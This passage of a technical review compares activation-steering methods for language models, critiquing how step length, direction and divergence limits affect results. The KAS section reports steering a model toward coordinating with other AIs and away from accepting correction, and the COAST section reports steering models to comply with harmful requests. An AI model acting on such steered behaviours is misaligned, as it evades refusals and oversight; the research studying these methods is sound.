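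The results are also somewhat optimistic for both methods. For each limit, Avitan and colleagues picked the round with the lowest leakage on the test data and reported that leakage, so a round with low leakage by chance could look like a better edit.

### What the small steps preserved

For gender, the new probe's average accuracy was 68.7% after the two projections alone. The full method, with a 5-point limit on the loss of control accuracy, reduced this to 53.9%, the same as always guessing the most common class. Accuracy at identifying professions fell by an average of 1.4 points, and by 3.4 points in the worst-affected model. Removing safety did not change average accuracy on its control task, judging helpfulness. For sycophancy, the projections had already removed nearly all the recoverable information, so the small steps had little left to remove.

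Attributes closely related to the one being removed were harder to preserve. Avitan and colleagues also removed each of 40 facial attributes from an image model's activations. MANCE++ stayed within the 1-point limit for 39 of the 40 when the control attributes were those least correlated with the one removed, but for only 19 when they were the most correlated. With controls such as lipstick and heavy make-up, leakage for the attribute "male" was 37.3 points even with a 5-point limit, compared with zero when the controls were unrelated. A small step protects the control attributes only if the method can find a direction that changes the concept without changing them.

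All these tests used probes to read the edited activations. Avitan and colleagues did not put the activations back into the language models and generate text, so their results don't show whether the models would still write coherently. They expect the same constraint to help with steering, but have not tested it.

### One full-radius step or many capped ones

MARS chooses a direction once and follows it for the full radius. MANCE can change direction after every tenth of a radius, which reduces the error from treating a curved manifold as flat. For example, from a point on a circle of radius 10, a single 10-unit step along the tangent ends 14.1 units from the centre, 4.1 outside the circle. Ten 1-unit steps, each at right angles to the line from the centre to the current position, end 10.5 units from the centre, 0.5 outside the circle. The error still grows with each step, because no step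 points back toward the circle.

If rᵢ stays constant, MANCE's 60 rounds can move an activation up to 6 radii from where it started, compared with one radius for MARS. It moves that far only if every step points in the same direction. If the steps were all at right angles to each other, the total displacement would be about 0.77 radii (0.1 × √60).

However, MANCE measures rᵢ again from each new position, so the radius grows if the activation drifts away from its neighbours. In the worst case, every step leads straight away from them and increases rᵢ by a tenth, which would make the radius about 300 times its original size after 60 rounds. The tangent directions make such a path unlikely, since neighbours rarely vary most along the line that leads away from them. The radius itself does not prevent it, and it allows the longest steps when the activation is furthest from the data.

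So the cap in MANCE keeps each step short relative to the current neighbourhood, but it sets no trust radius on the total displacement. One could add a trust radius by also limiting the distance from the original activation, for instance to the initial neighbourhood radius (the value of rᵢ before the first round). The activation could still change direction 60 times within that limit.

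## Choosing which cluster to steer toward

A behaviour can occupy several separate clusters of activations. Truthful answers, for example, include confident statements, careful hedges and refusals to comment. A difference-of-means vector averages over all of them, so it may point between the clusters and suit no individual input. Van Looveren and Klaise addressed this in input space by choosing a prototype for each input, and several steering methods now do something similar with activations. Changing the target usually changes the step length too, so it is hard to tell which change improved the result.

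### Four centroids in two dimensions

Suppose the examples without a behaviour form two clusters of equal size, with centroids N₁ = (0, 4) and N₂ = (0, −4). The examples with the behaviour form two more, with centroids P₁ = (6, 12) and P₂ = (6, −12). The difference of means is (6, 0). Adding it to an activation at N₁ gives (6, 4), which is still 8 units from P₁. No other steering strength brings the activation closer to P₁, because the vector has no vertical component.

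The vector from N₁ to P₁ is (6, 8), which is 10 units long. The average vector is 6 units long and points in a different direction, because the vertical parts of the two clusters' vectors cancel. The table shows the effects of changing direction and length separately, using the final distance from P₁ for an activation that starts at N₁.

| Step length | Along the difference of means | Along (6, 8) |
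|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 8.9 | 0 |

In this example, the better direction matters more than the longer step. Changing only the direction halves the remaining distance, while taking a longer step in the original direction makes the result slightly worse.

### Matching clusters in IDEEA

Wang, Li and colleagues (*IDEEA*, 2026) steer attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each gather information from earlier tokens. In Llama 2 7B, a head's activation has 128 numbers. For each head, they use k-means to divide the activations of positive examples into n clusters and those of negative examples into another n. They then pair each negative cluster with a different positive one, giving n vectors of the form C_i⁺ − C_j⁻.

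There are n! possible pairings, or 720 for n = 6. Wang and colleagues try them all and keep the one whose vectors have the highest average cosine similarity to each other. In the example, pairing N₁ with P₁ and N₂ with P₂ gives (6, 8) and (6, −8), whose cosine similarity is −0.28. The crossed pairing gives (6, −16) and (6, 16), whose cosine similarity is −0.75, so they would keep the first pairing.

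They test two rules for choosing a vector for each token:

- Nearest-cluster finds the closest of the 2n centroids and uses the vector attached to it.
- Min-perp uses the vector with the smallest part at right angles to the activation, in order to change the activation's direction as little as possible.

Nearest-cluster also steers activations that are already in the target region. From P₁, it would move an activation another (6, 8), away from every example. Min-perp can choose a vector that points directly opposite to the activation, because such a vector also has no perpendicular component. For an activation at (−3, 4), near N₁, min-perp chooses (6, −8) and ends 3 units from the other negative centroid, while nearest-cluster chooses (6, 8) and ends 3 units from P₁.

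Steering changes a head's activation from a to a + ασv, where v is the chosen vector and σ is the standard deviation of that head's activations. Wang and colleagues rank the heads by how accurately a linear classifier separates positive from negative examples, then steer only the top-ranked ones. They tried α = 2, 4 and 6 with two to six clusters, and steered one to three times as many heads as a layer contains.

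### Results for IDEEA

The main test ran TruthfulQA on six models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of answers that two judge models rated both truthful and informative. ITI adds one mean vector to each selected head, and CAA adds one mean vector to the residual stream at one layer. SEA applies the same pair of projections to every activation at the layers it edits.

| Model | No steering | ITI | CAA | SEA | Min-perp | Nearest-cluster |
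|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 56.7 | 50.9 | 78.0 | 88.4 | 78.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.6 | 77.5 | 74.7 | 83.5 | 81.5 | 82.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.7 | 81.0 | 80.5 | 81.0 | 83.3 | 84.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 68.9 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 81.5 | 74.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.5 | 77.0 | 69.4 | 74.9 | 74.9 | 79.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 27.9 | 46.3 | 29.9 | 27.6 | 57.2 | 52.9 |

These scores use the settings that did best on the test questions. When Wang and colleagues chose the settings on other questions, the scores differed by an average of 0.7 points. With those settings, min-perp improved on the unsteered score by an average of 34.2%, compared with 28.5% for nearest-cluster, 17.4% for SEA and 16.2% for ITI.

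Much of min-perp's lead over SEA comes from Gemma 2 2B, where min-perp doubled a very low score. Across the other five models, the average gain was about 20% for min-perp and 21% for SEA. SEA learns no clusters, but its projections still move different activations by different amounts. On Llama 2 7B, CAA's single vector nearly matched min-perp, so min-perp's large improvement over ITI there doesn't show that the model needs several directions.

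Wang and colleagues attribute ITI's poor result in Llama 2 7B to more refusals, such as "I have no comment". But in their counts, refusals fell from 36.5% of answers without steering to 30.6% with ITI, while other uninformative answers rose from about 0.5% to 14.5%. Min-perp reduced refusals to 8.1%, which fits the idea that a single vector can push varied inputs toward an unhelpful kind of truthful answer, although refusals were not ITI's main problem.

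Wang and colleagues tested other tasks only in Llama 3 8B, and the advantage varied. Min-perp turned left-leaning statements into right-leaning ones 50.6% of the time, compared with 45.6% for CAA and 36.6% for ITI. Nearest-cluster made 84.7% of replies to toxic prompts safe, compared with 79.1% for ITI, but steering along a single direction from a sparse autoencoder reached 91.7%. In a game about dividing money with a stranger, nearest-cluster strengthened four social traits by an average of 292%, slightly more than ITI's 269%.

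### Cluster count, matching and strength

Choosing the nearest positive and negative centroids separately, rather than in fixed pairs, lowered the TruthfulQA score by an average of 3.3 points compared with the nearest-cluster method. Setting the numbers of positive and negative clusters separately for each head lowered it by another 4.1 points. Pairing similar vectors therefore seems to protect against noisy clusters.

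In Llama 2 7B, both rules beat ITI with any number of clusters from two to six and did best with five or six. But in three of the six models, min-perp did best with two clusters. More clusters can follow the target region more closely, but each centroid averages fewer examples.

Wang and colleagues report the best steering strengths (α) but not how the score changed with α. In four models, ITI and nearest-cluster did best with the same heads and the same α, which helps separate the effect of direction from that of step length. Nearest-cluster scored 22 points higher than ITI in Llama 2 7B and 2.5 to 5 points higher in the other three. In Mistral, it scored 3 points higher while steering the same 64 heads at half ITI's strength.

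If all the vectors had length 1, most of these gains must have come from direction. However, Wang and colleagues say they rescaled the mean vector to length 1 but do not say whether they rescaled the cluster vectors. If the cluster vectors kept their original lengths, the same α could produce very different step lengths. A useful control would rescale all the vectors to length 1 and assign them to tokens at random. If random assignment worked equally well, choosing the right cluster would not explain the gain.

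### Blending several cluster vectors

In *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) combine steering vectors from several clusters instead of choosing one cluster. They match source clusters to target clusters with optimal transport, which finds the pairing with the lowest total squared distance and lets one cluster split its weight between several others. The steering vector is a weighted average of the vectors between matched centroids, with more weight for source clusters near the activation. With only one source cluster and one target cluster, it is the ordinary difference of means.

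The blended vector also changes length with position. In the four-centroid example, an activation near N₁ could get a vector close to (6, 8), about 10 units long. One halfway between N₁ and N₂ would get (6, 0), which is 6 units long. Activations between clusters therefore move less, even with the same α.

In tests of refusal steering on seven models, the blended vector was 1 to 7 percentage points more effective than the mean vector, and average benchmark scores differed by less than a point. The gain is modest, and the tests don't show how much of it came from changing the vector's direction and how much from changing its length.

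### Prototypes of step-by-step reasoning

Kayan and Zhang (2025), in *Prototype-Based Dynamic Steering for Large Language Models*, clustered changes in activations instead of the activations. They gave Llama 3 8B each training problem twice, once with "Let's think step by step" and once without it, and subtracted the second activation from the first. They grouped these differences with k-means and used each group's centroid, μ_j, as a prototype. These prototypes are offsets, unlike the centroids in IDEEA.

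For a new problem, they project the last prompt token's activation h onto every prototype and add up the results:

v(h) = Σ_j (h·μ_j/‖μ_j‖²)μ_j

The method then adds αv(h) to the activation once, at the start of the reply. Every prototype contributes in proportion to how far the activation already points along it, so this rule does not choose a cluster.

The angles between prototypes were only 8 to 22 degrees, so when all the projections are positive, the steering vector is at most 22 degrees from the difference of means. Its length varies much more. If k prototypes share roughly the direction u, the vector is about k(h·u)u.

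Kayan and Zhang list nine clusters for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With nine prototypes and α = 1, an activation with a projection of 0.5 moves about 4.5 units, and one with a projection of 2 moves about 18. An activation with a projection of −1 moves 9 units backwards, away from step-by-step reasoning. Steering with the mean vector would move all three activations the same distance in the same direction. Adding prototypes also lengthens the step, even if they contain no new information.

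The table shows accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on AQuA-RAT, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems.

| Prompt | GSM8K: no steering | Mean vector | Prototypes | AQuA-RAT: no steering | Mean vector | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think step by step | 71 | 75 | 78 | 49 | 50 | 53 |
| No instruction | 68 | 74 | 78 | 46 | 50 | 53 |
| Answer immediately | 11 | 18 | 21 | 29 | 30 | 31 |

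On GSM8K, the mean vector already provided more than half of the improvement. The AQuA-RAT test had 254 questions, so a 3-point lead is only about eight questions. When the prompt asked for an immediate answer, replies to GSM8K problems stayed about seven tokens long, so the improvement there did not come from writing out the reasoning.

Steering had little effect on accuracy on BIG-Bench, a collection of varied tasks. Averaged over five tasks and three kinds of prompt, the 8B model's accuracy was 23.3% without steering, 22.7% with the mean vector and 24.1% with prototypes. In the 70B model, the averages were 34.5%, 33.1% and 35.1%. The largest gain was on a geometry task, where prototypes raised the 8B model's accuracy from 34.3% to 41.8%. A rise from 0% to 6.2% on physics came from one more correct answer out of 16 questions.

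Without steering, the 8B model's accuracy on a task about the order of events was between 57% and 60%, depending on the prompt. Steering with the mean vector lowered it to 50.5% for every prompt, while steering with prototypes changed it by at most 1.5 points. A shorter step or a better direction would explain the smaller change equally well.

Kayan and Zhang found that rescaling the prototypes to length 1 left accuracy unchanged, and they argue from this that direction explains their gains. But the length of a prototype cancels in the projection formula, so rescaling could not have changed accuracy. The test doesn't show whether the length of the steering vector, which still varies with h, contributes to the gains.

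The steering strengths are also unclear. The appendix describes α as fixed at 1, but a table there lists α = 10 for immediate answers on both mathematics sets and α = 7 for AQuA-RAT without an instruction. If the table is correct, the rise from 11% to 21% came with ten times the usual strength. The angles between prototypes are narrow, so their advantage over the mean vector more likely comes from step length than from direction.

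### A direction that changes with position

*Kernelized Activation Steering* does without clusters and uses every reference example directly. Its method, KAS, weights examples with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. The default is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/(2σ²))

which is 1 for identical activations and falls toward zero with distance. The bandwidth σ is the median distance between reference activations. If b is a target example, a is a source example and x₀ is the starting activation, each update is

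g = (1/σ²)·[mean of k(x, b)(b − x) − mean of k(x, a)(a − x)] − λ(x − x₀)

x ← x + ηg/‖g‖

The update moves the activation toward target examples and away from source examples, giving nearby examples the most weight. With the linear kernel k(x, y) = x·y and λ = 0, g is the difference of means v, and the update is the same as ordinary steering with η = α‖v‖. If σ is very large, the default kernel's weights are all close to 1, so it gives nearly the same direction.

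With the four centroids as the reference examples, σ = 13.5. A 10-unit KAS step from N₁ ends at about (7.9, 10.1), 2.7 units from P₁. A 10-unit step from N₁ along the difference of means ends 8.9 units from P₁. KAS doesn't point exactly at P₁ because of the pull of P₂ and the push from N₂.

Dividing by ‖g‖ makes each step exactly η units long, so the activation's position affects only the step's direction. The step can therefore overshoot a nearby target, just as a fixed vector can. At equal η, any difference between KAS and mean-vector steering must come from the direction of the step.

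The published comparison instead uses the best step size for each method. The researchers steered Gemma 2 9B on multiple-choice questions while a system prompt discouraged the target behaviour. The table gives the average probability of the matching answer, in percent, and the chosen strengths. The researchers took α from a sweep of unscaled mean vectors.

| Behaviour | No steering | Mean vector | KAS | α | η |
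|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 40.2 | 2.5 | 300 |
| Accepting correction | 0.05 | 33.8 | 43.5 | 2.5 | 275 |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 55.0 | 2.5 | 400 |
| Myopic reward | 1.3 | 49.6 | 58.5 | 5 | 435 |

The mean vectors would need lengths of 120, 110, 160 and 87 for the two methods to have moved activations equally far. The paper doesn't give their lengths, so the comparison can't separate the effect of direction from that of distance. No method had much effect on two other behaviours, survival instinct and sycophancy. Without the discouraging prompt, KAS led by 7.6 points on hallucination but by less than 2.5 on the other three behaviours in the table.

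Several of these probabilities are close to 50%, so the model's answers may not have depended on the question, as in the persona tests of Bigelow and colleagues. Steps of several hundred units could cause this. The multiple-choice test did not measure general performance. In separate refusal tests that limited the rise in perplexity, KAS had a larger effect than the mean vector in two of three models and the same effect in the third.

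The researchers also derived a limit on η below which a step always raises the steering score. This score uses the kernel to measure how much more an activation resembles target examples than source examples. They tuned η instead, because the limit can be much smaller than the step sizes that work best. In the test with the clearest range of strengths, they steered an image generator toward a cyberpunk style. KAS produced more of the style than a mean-based method at most strengths, and near a strength of 1 the images still matched their prompts well.

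### Why λ does not set a trust radius

The penalty λ(x − x₀) is meant to keep the activation near its starting point. It is zero on the first step, because x still equals x₀. Most of the experiments used one step and set λ to 0, so they don't measure its effect.

Even with several steps, λ would not limit the length of each step, because the method rescales g after subtracting the penalty. If the penalty is strong, a 300-unit first step leads to a 300-unit second step back toward the start. With σ = 100, the kernel part of g is at most about 0.012 units long, so after a 300-unit step, any λ above 0.00004 makes the penalty larger than the kernel part. Clipping the total displacement, or letting steps shrink as g does, would control the distance more directly. Following curved coordinates, which also varies the direction with position, would need a separate distance limit too.

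### Changing the step length without changing the target

Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, ran the opposite experiment. They kept one direction d for each layer and varied only the coefficient:

h′ = h + (c·h + c₀)d

They learned c and c₀ for each layer from only ten example prompts and completions per task. The direction d has length 1, so the size of the coefficient is the step length, and a negative coefficient reverses the step. They also tried random directions, so the effects of direction and strength can be compared. The table gives average accuracy on 11 tasks.

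| Direction and coefficient | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept direction, fixed | 65.1 | 74.4 | 73.8 | 51.3 |
| Concept direction, learned | 86.5 | 88.0 | 83.6 | 58.9 |
| Random direction, fixed | 32.0 | 35.6 | 24.7 | 22.9 |
| Random direction, learned | 72.4 | 65.6 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

Steering along a concept direction scored 8 to 21 points higher with a learned coefficient than with a fixed one. In Qwen, a random direction with learned coefficients beat the concept direction with a fixed coefficient. A good direction still helped in every case, adding 12 to 22 points when the coefficients were learned.

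Averaged over the four models, learned coefficients raised accuracy on GSM8K from 42% to 76%, but changed success at making text more positive by only 1.5 points and slightly weakened steering toward overly complex vocabulary. A different step length could therefore produce a much larger gain on GSM8K than the 3 to 4 points by which Kayan and Zhang's method beat the mean vector.

However, Hsu and colleagues' learned coefficients do more than correct the distance. Training on example answers can encode part of the task in c, which is how a random direction can become useful. The learned coefficients also vary by layer, whereas the fixed coefficient was the same at every layer. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues' gated steering adapts strength without training on answers, and its average accuracy in the same tests was within about 3 points of a fixed coefficient's. Adapting the step length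 can matter as much as choosing a better target, but only if the rule for adapting it is good.

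## Limiting the change in outputs and in other features

MARS and MANCE set the length of a step from distances between activations. But two steps of the same length can change a model's output by very different amounts, because later layers respond strongly to some directions and hardly at all to others. Some methods therefore limit a step's effect on the next-token probabilities or on features other than the target, instead of limiting its length.

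### How sensitivity depends on direction

Suppose we move an activation γ units along a direction v of length 1. If γ is small, the resulting KL divergence is about

KL ≈ ½γ²q

The number q measures how sensitive the output is to movement along v. Moving one unit along v changes the logits of different tokens by different amounts, and q is the variance of those changes, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a formula of the same form for small steering strengths, with the variance of M as q.

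Suppose "yes" and "no" each have a probability of 0.5, and moving one unit along a direction raises the logit of "yes" by 2 and lowers that of "no" by 2. Then q = 4. If we allow a divergence of 0.02, the step is γ = √(2 × 0.02/4) = 0.1. Along a direction with q = 0.04, the same limit allows a step of 1.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how much q varies with direction in *FishBack*. They write q = vᵀGv, with G = JᵀHJ. J describes how the final activation responds to a small shift at the steered layer, and H describes how the probabilities respond to the final activation. In GPT-2 Small, G had condition numbers of about 10⁷, so q was about ten million times as large along the most sensitive direction as along the least sensitive one. By the formula, a step along the least sensitive direction must be about 3,000 times as long to cause the same divergence.

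A longer step can therefore cause less divergence. Suppose an activation has two coordinates with sensitivities of 100 and 1, and a concept's score rises by 1 for each unit of movement along either. To raise the score by 0.1, we could move by (0.05, 0.05), which is 0.071 units long and causes a divergence of about 0.126. We could also move by (0.001, 0.099), which is 0.099 units long but causes a divergence of only about 0.005. A trust radius of 0.08 would allow the first step and forbid the second, even though the first causes much more divergence.

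If g is the direction in which the concept score rises fastest and ρ is the wanted increase, the step with the least divergence is

ρ·G⁻¹g/(gᵀG⁻¹g)

Wang and colleagues tested this on three changes of verb form, such as "run" to "runs". They compared methods at equal concept change and measured the divergence among all the other tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the median ratio of the divergence under difference-of-means steering to that under their method was 2.2 at early and middle layers. It was 1.8 in Qwen3-8B and 1.4 in GPT-2 Small. Three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, their method's advantage over a version that treats all directions alike was no longer significant. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, had already proved a similar result for activations that feed directly into the softmax.

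The approximation can also be badly wrong for larger steps. In the earlier example, suppose "no" starts with a probability of 0.999 and "yes" with 0.001. The sensitivity falls to 0.016, so the formula predicts a divergence of 0.03 for a 2-unit step toward "yes". That step would raise the probability of "yes" to about 0.75, giving a divergence of 1.37. Steering often aims at answers that the model rarely gives, and in those cases a small q at the start does not reliably mean that a long step will have a small effect.

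### A step length from a divergence limit

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025), in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*, replaced the approximation with an upper bound. They wanted to shorten the step-by-step reasoning that models write before answering a mathematics question. For 50 questions, they collected a model's own wordy solution and a concise one written by GPT-4o. The steering vector v is the mean activation at the end of the concise solutions minus the mean at the end of the wordy ones. They added γv to the activations at one layer for every token the model generated.

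A step of γ changes the logits by γWv + r, where W is the logits' response to a small shift and r is the error from treating that response as constant. If W changes by at most L per unit of movement, r is at most ½Lγ² long. The KL divergence is never more than a quarter of the squared length of the change in logits. With a = ‖Wv‖, this gives

KL ≤ ¼a²γ² + ¼aLγ³ + (1/16)L²γ⁴

In the first yes-or-no example, a² = 2² + 2² = 8, so the leading term is 2γ², the same as ½γ²q. With L = 0 and a limit of 0.02, the largest step is again 0.1. To allow for curvature, Azizi and colleagues drop the γ⁴ term, solve the remaining equation for γ, and reduce the result slightly to compensate. With L = 10, their formula gives a step of about 0.081.

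For a vocabulary of realistic size, the bound is much stricter than the approximation, because a gives every token's logit equal weight, even if the token is very improbable. Suppose one unit of movement raises or lowers each of 100,000 logits by 1 at random. Then q is about 1, but a² is 100,000. With a divergence limit of 0.001, the approximation allows a step of 0.045, while the bound allows only 0.0002.

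Azizi and colleagues set the limit at 0.001 without explaining why. They estimate a as the median over 50 calibration activations and L as the 95th percentile. Because a is a median, about half of those activations are more sensitive than the estimate, so the limit is not guaranteed for them. They also measure curvature only at the starting points, which gives little indication of whether a plateau ends further along.

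The strengths in the experiments were 0.275, 0.46 and 0.50 for the three models. A step that satisfied the bound would move the logit vector a distance of at most 0.063, so no token's odds could change by more than about 9%. Such small changes seem unlikely to halve the length of a solution, so the strengths probably exceeded the bound. The paper reports neither a nor the measured divergence, which would settle the question.

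### Reasoning length and accuracy

The method shortened the reasoning. The table gives the average number of tokens, with accuracy in brackets. For the middle column, the model was prompted to keep each step to five words.

| Model and test | No steering | Short-step prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, MATH500 | 3,984 (88.8%) | 1,852 (88.2%) | 1,543 (89.0%) |
| Qwen 7B, GSM8K | 1,080 (88.6%) | 550 (87.9%) | 536 (88.6%) |
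| Llama 8B, MATH500 | 3,554 (89.2%) | 3,028 (88.8%) | 2,353 (89.2%) |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 2,610 (89.1%) | 914 (89.1%) | 850 (89.3%) |
| QwQ 32B, MATH500 | 4,508 (93.8%) | 3,400 (93.8%) | 2,222 (94.2%) |
| QwQ 32B, GSM8K | 1,530 (96.5%) | 1,116 (96.2%) | 830 (96.4%) |

Steering cut the length by 34% to 67%, and accuracy never fell by more than 0.1 points. On GSM8K, the prompt did almost as well in the two smaller models. The calibration questions came from the same datasets as the test questions, but this seems to have had little effect. With a vector built from GSM8K questions, the Qwen model averaged 1,631 tokens on MATH500 with 88.8% accuracy.

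In a sweep of steering strengths from 0 to 0.5 on the Qwen model, accuracy began to fall near the calculated strength of 0.275. Azizi and colleagues see this as support for their formula. But when curvature is small, the calculated strength is proportional to the square root of the divergence limit, so raising the limit from 0.001 to 0.004 would have doubled it. The match is good evidence only if they chose 0.001 before seeing the sweep. They also show the match for only one model.

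### Small changes over many tokens

Even if the divergence is limited to 0.001 per token, it could add up to about 4 over a solution of 3,984 tokens. A solution written by the unsteered model would then typically be about 54 (e^3.984) times less probable under the steered model than under the unsteered one.

A limit on the divergence at each token can still allow a large change in the length of solutions. If a model stops with a probability of 1 in 3,984 at each token, its solutions average 3,984 tokens. Raising that probability to 1 in 1,543 shortens them by 61%, yet the divergence at each token is only 0.00016, well within the limit. Shorter solutions are the aim here, but the same limit would also permit an equally large unwanted change.

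The bound also covers only the direct effect of the current token's step. When every token is steered, the attention layers carry the effects of earlier steps to later tokens, so even the divergence at a single position can be larger than the bound.

### Reward with a penalty on divergence

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, start from the divergence over the whole reply. Their method, MISVO, searches for steering vectors that maximise

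average reward − λ·KL(steered replies ‖ unsteered replies)

The reward is a score for a finished reply, such as the share of tests that a program passes. MISVO steers the final activation, just before the logits, and learns a separate vector u_t for each position in the reply. It restarts the search for every prompt.

The divergence term is hard to optimise directly. Changing u_t affects the token at position t and also the text that follows, which changes the divergence at every later position. Estimates of this indirect effect from sampled replies are noisy. MISVO therefore replaces the divergence with

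½ Σ u_tᵀF_t u_t

where F_t does the job of G. No layers lie between the steered activation and the logits, so F_t needs only the output matrix and the token probabilities. MISVO averages it over the unsteered replies from the first round and then keeps it fixed.

In each round, the model writes several replies. MISVO moves u_t toward the tokens in replies that scored better than the others and subtracts a penalty term, λF_t u_t. After the last round, it returns the best reply from all rounds. Entesari and colleagues prove that the penalty term matches the true gradient of the divergence for very small vectors. The error bound grows with the square of the vectors' length and with the number of tokens.

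The penalty acts as a soft trust radius measured in divergence instead of distance. If the reward were linear with gradient g, the best vector would be F⁻¹g/λ, which points the same way as the least-divergence step that Wang and colleagues derived. Doubling λ would halve the vector's length and cut the approximate divergence to a quarter. But λ does not cap the divergence, and the step will be longer for prompts where there is more reward to gain.

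### Rewards and measured divergence

Entesari and colleagues compared MISVO with AISP, which searches for steering vectors using random perturbations, and with choosing the best of an equal number of unsteered replies. A reward model scored the replies to 500 prompts from a dataset of human preferences, and tests scored the replies to 120 programming problems. The table gives the score of the best reply.

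| Model | Preference: unsteered | AISP | MISVO | Code: unsteered | AISP | MISVO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5 1.2B | 8.70 | 9.09 | 9.29 | 70.3% | 67.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9.10 | 9.27 | 9.56 | 73.9% | 74.2% | 76.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.78 | 11.07 | 10.80 | 73.3% | 70.8% | 73.3% |
| Phi-4 14B | 9.81 | 10.00 | 10.25 | – | – | – |

MISVO had the highest score in five of the seven comparisons and tied with unsteered sampling in one. In the two models that were timed, it took about twice as long as unsteered sampling, which could have tried about twice as many replies in the same time. On the preference task, the same reward model guided the search and scored the result, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that model's errors.

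They also measured divergence on 100 preference prompts with the smallest model. The length in the table combines the vectors at all positions.

| Method | Reward | Length of steering | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MISVO | 9.60 | 340 | 47.5 |
| No penalty | 9.31 | 475 | 162.2 |
| AISP | 9.28 | 2,632 | 303.9 |
| Direct KL penalty | 8.49 | 459 | 120.1 |
| Penalty on squared length | 8.39 | 48 | 0.92 |
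| Best of 256 unsteered replies | 8.89 | – | – |

With the penalty, MISVO's vectors were 28% shorter and the divergence was 71% lower than without it. If divergence grew with the square of the length, the shorter vectors alone would have cut it by only 49%. The penalty therefore seems to have moved the vectors into less sensitive directions as well as shortening them.

Even so, MISVO is minimally invasive only compared with other steering methods. The replies had at most 512 tokens, so a divergence of 47.5 is at least 0.09 per token, about 90 times the limit that Azizi and colleagues set. Choosing the best of 256 unsteered replies cannot make any reply more than 256 times as probable, so its divergence stays below log 256, or about 5.5. The comparison is rough because Entesari and colleagues measured divergence along unsteered replies. Their measurement leaves out the effect of steering the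 text into unusual contexts, where the vectors may do more damage.

At this setting, the penalty on squared length was so strong that it hardly changed the model. A weaker one might have earned more reward at a moderate divergence, so the poor result doesn't show that limiting distance is a bad idea. With so little change, the best steered reply should have scored about as well as the best unsteered one, but it scored 0.5 lower, so differences of that size may have causes other than steering. A fair test would vary λ for each penalty and compare the rewards at equal divergence.

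### The least change in other features

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, limit changes inside the network instead of in its output. By collateral damage they mean unintended changes in how strongly an activation expresses features other than the target. Their method, COAST, rescales the activation h and the target direction d to length 1. It then looks for the steered activation x that minimises

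(x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), with ‖x‖ = 1 and d·x = α

The conditions fix the new activation's length and its cosine with the target direction. Moving the activation from h to x changes its component along a feature f by f·(x − h). The quantity to minimise is the average squared change over the other features, which equals (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h), where Σ is the average of ffᵀ over those features.

Suppose h = (1, 0, 0), d = (0, 0, 1) and α = 0.6, and there are two other features, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Rotating h straight toward d gives (0.8, 0, 0.6). This changes the two features by −0.2 and 0.48, so the sum of squared changes is 0.27. The activation (0.71, −0.38, 0.6) has the same length and the same cosine with d, but the sum is only 0.15, because its negative second coordinate offsets part of the unwanted rise in the second feature, which overlaps with d. However, this activation is further from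 h, at a distance of 0.77 instead of 0.63.

The activations that meet both conditions form a circle in three dimensions, like a line of latitude on a globe, and a sphere in higher dimensions. COAST starts where the straight rotation reaches this set, then moves within it to reduce the damage. Nguyen and colleagues prove that following the gradient continuously from that starting point leads to the best solution. They reduce the exact problem to a search for one number, but in their experiments they take a single gradient step.

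No one has a complete list of a model's features, so the method estimates Σ as the average of hhᵀ over 100,000 tokens of web text. A direction gets a high weight if ordinary activations have large components along it. The method then divides Σ by its largest eigenvalue and uses a step size of 0.3. Along a direction with 1% of the largest weight, the raw step corrects only 0.6% of the unwanted change. One step can therefore protect a few dominant directions but does little for the rest.

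### COAST against ordinary steering

Nguyen and colleagues steered four models to comply with harmful requests and measured accuracy on six benchmarks of 100 questions each. At the same level of steering success, accuracy was up to 20% higher with COAST than with a fixed added vector. Angular Steering preserved accuracy but often failed to change the behaviour. The table compares COAST with straight rotation, which uses the same fixed length and target cosine but ignores Σ. The figures are percentages averaged over all steering strengths.

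| Model | Compliance: rotation | COAST | Accuracy: rotation | COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

On average, COAST raised compliance by 0.5 points and accuracy by 0.1 points over straight rotation. Nearly all of COAST's advantage over a fixed vector must therefore come from something it shares with straight rotation. Two candidates are fixing the length and the rule for setting the target cosine.

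That rule multiplies α by the absolute value of the activation's starting cosine with d. Since α lies between −1 and 1, steering can weaken or reverse an activation's alignment but never strengthen it. With α = −1 and straight rotation, an activation with a cosine of 0.5 moves a distance equal to its own length, while one with a cosine of 0.05 moves only a tenth of its length. Like the projection methods that Herbster and colleagues tested, the rule has little effect on tokens that have little to do with the target.

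Nguyen and colleagues also found that measured collateral damage correlated with accuracy in Qwen2.5-14B, with a coefficient stronger than −0.9. However, they got these points by varying the steering strength, and stronger steering both raises the damage score and lowers accuracy, so plain squared distance might have correlated just as well. A better test would compare steps of equal length with different damage scores.

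### Features missing from the estimate

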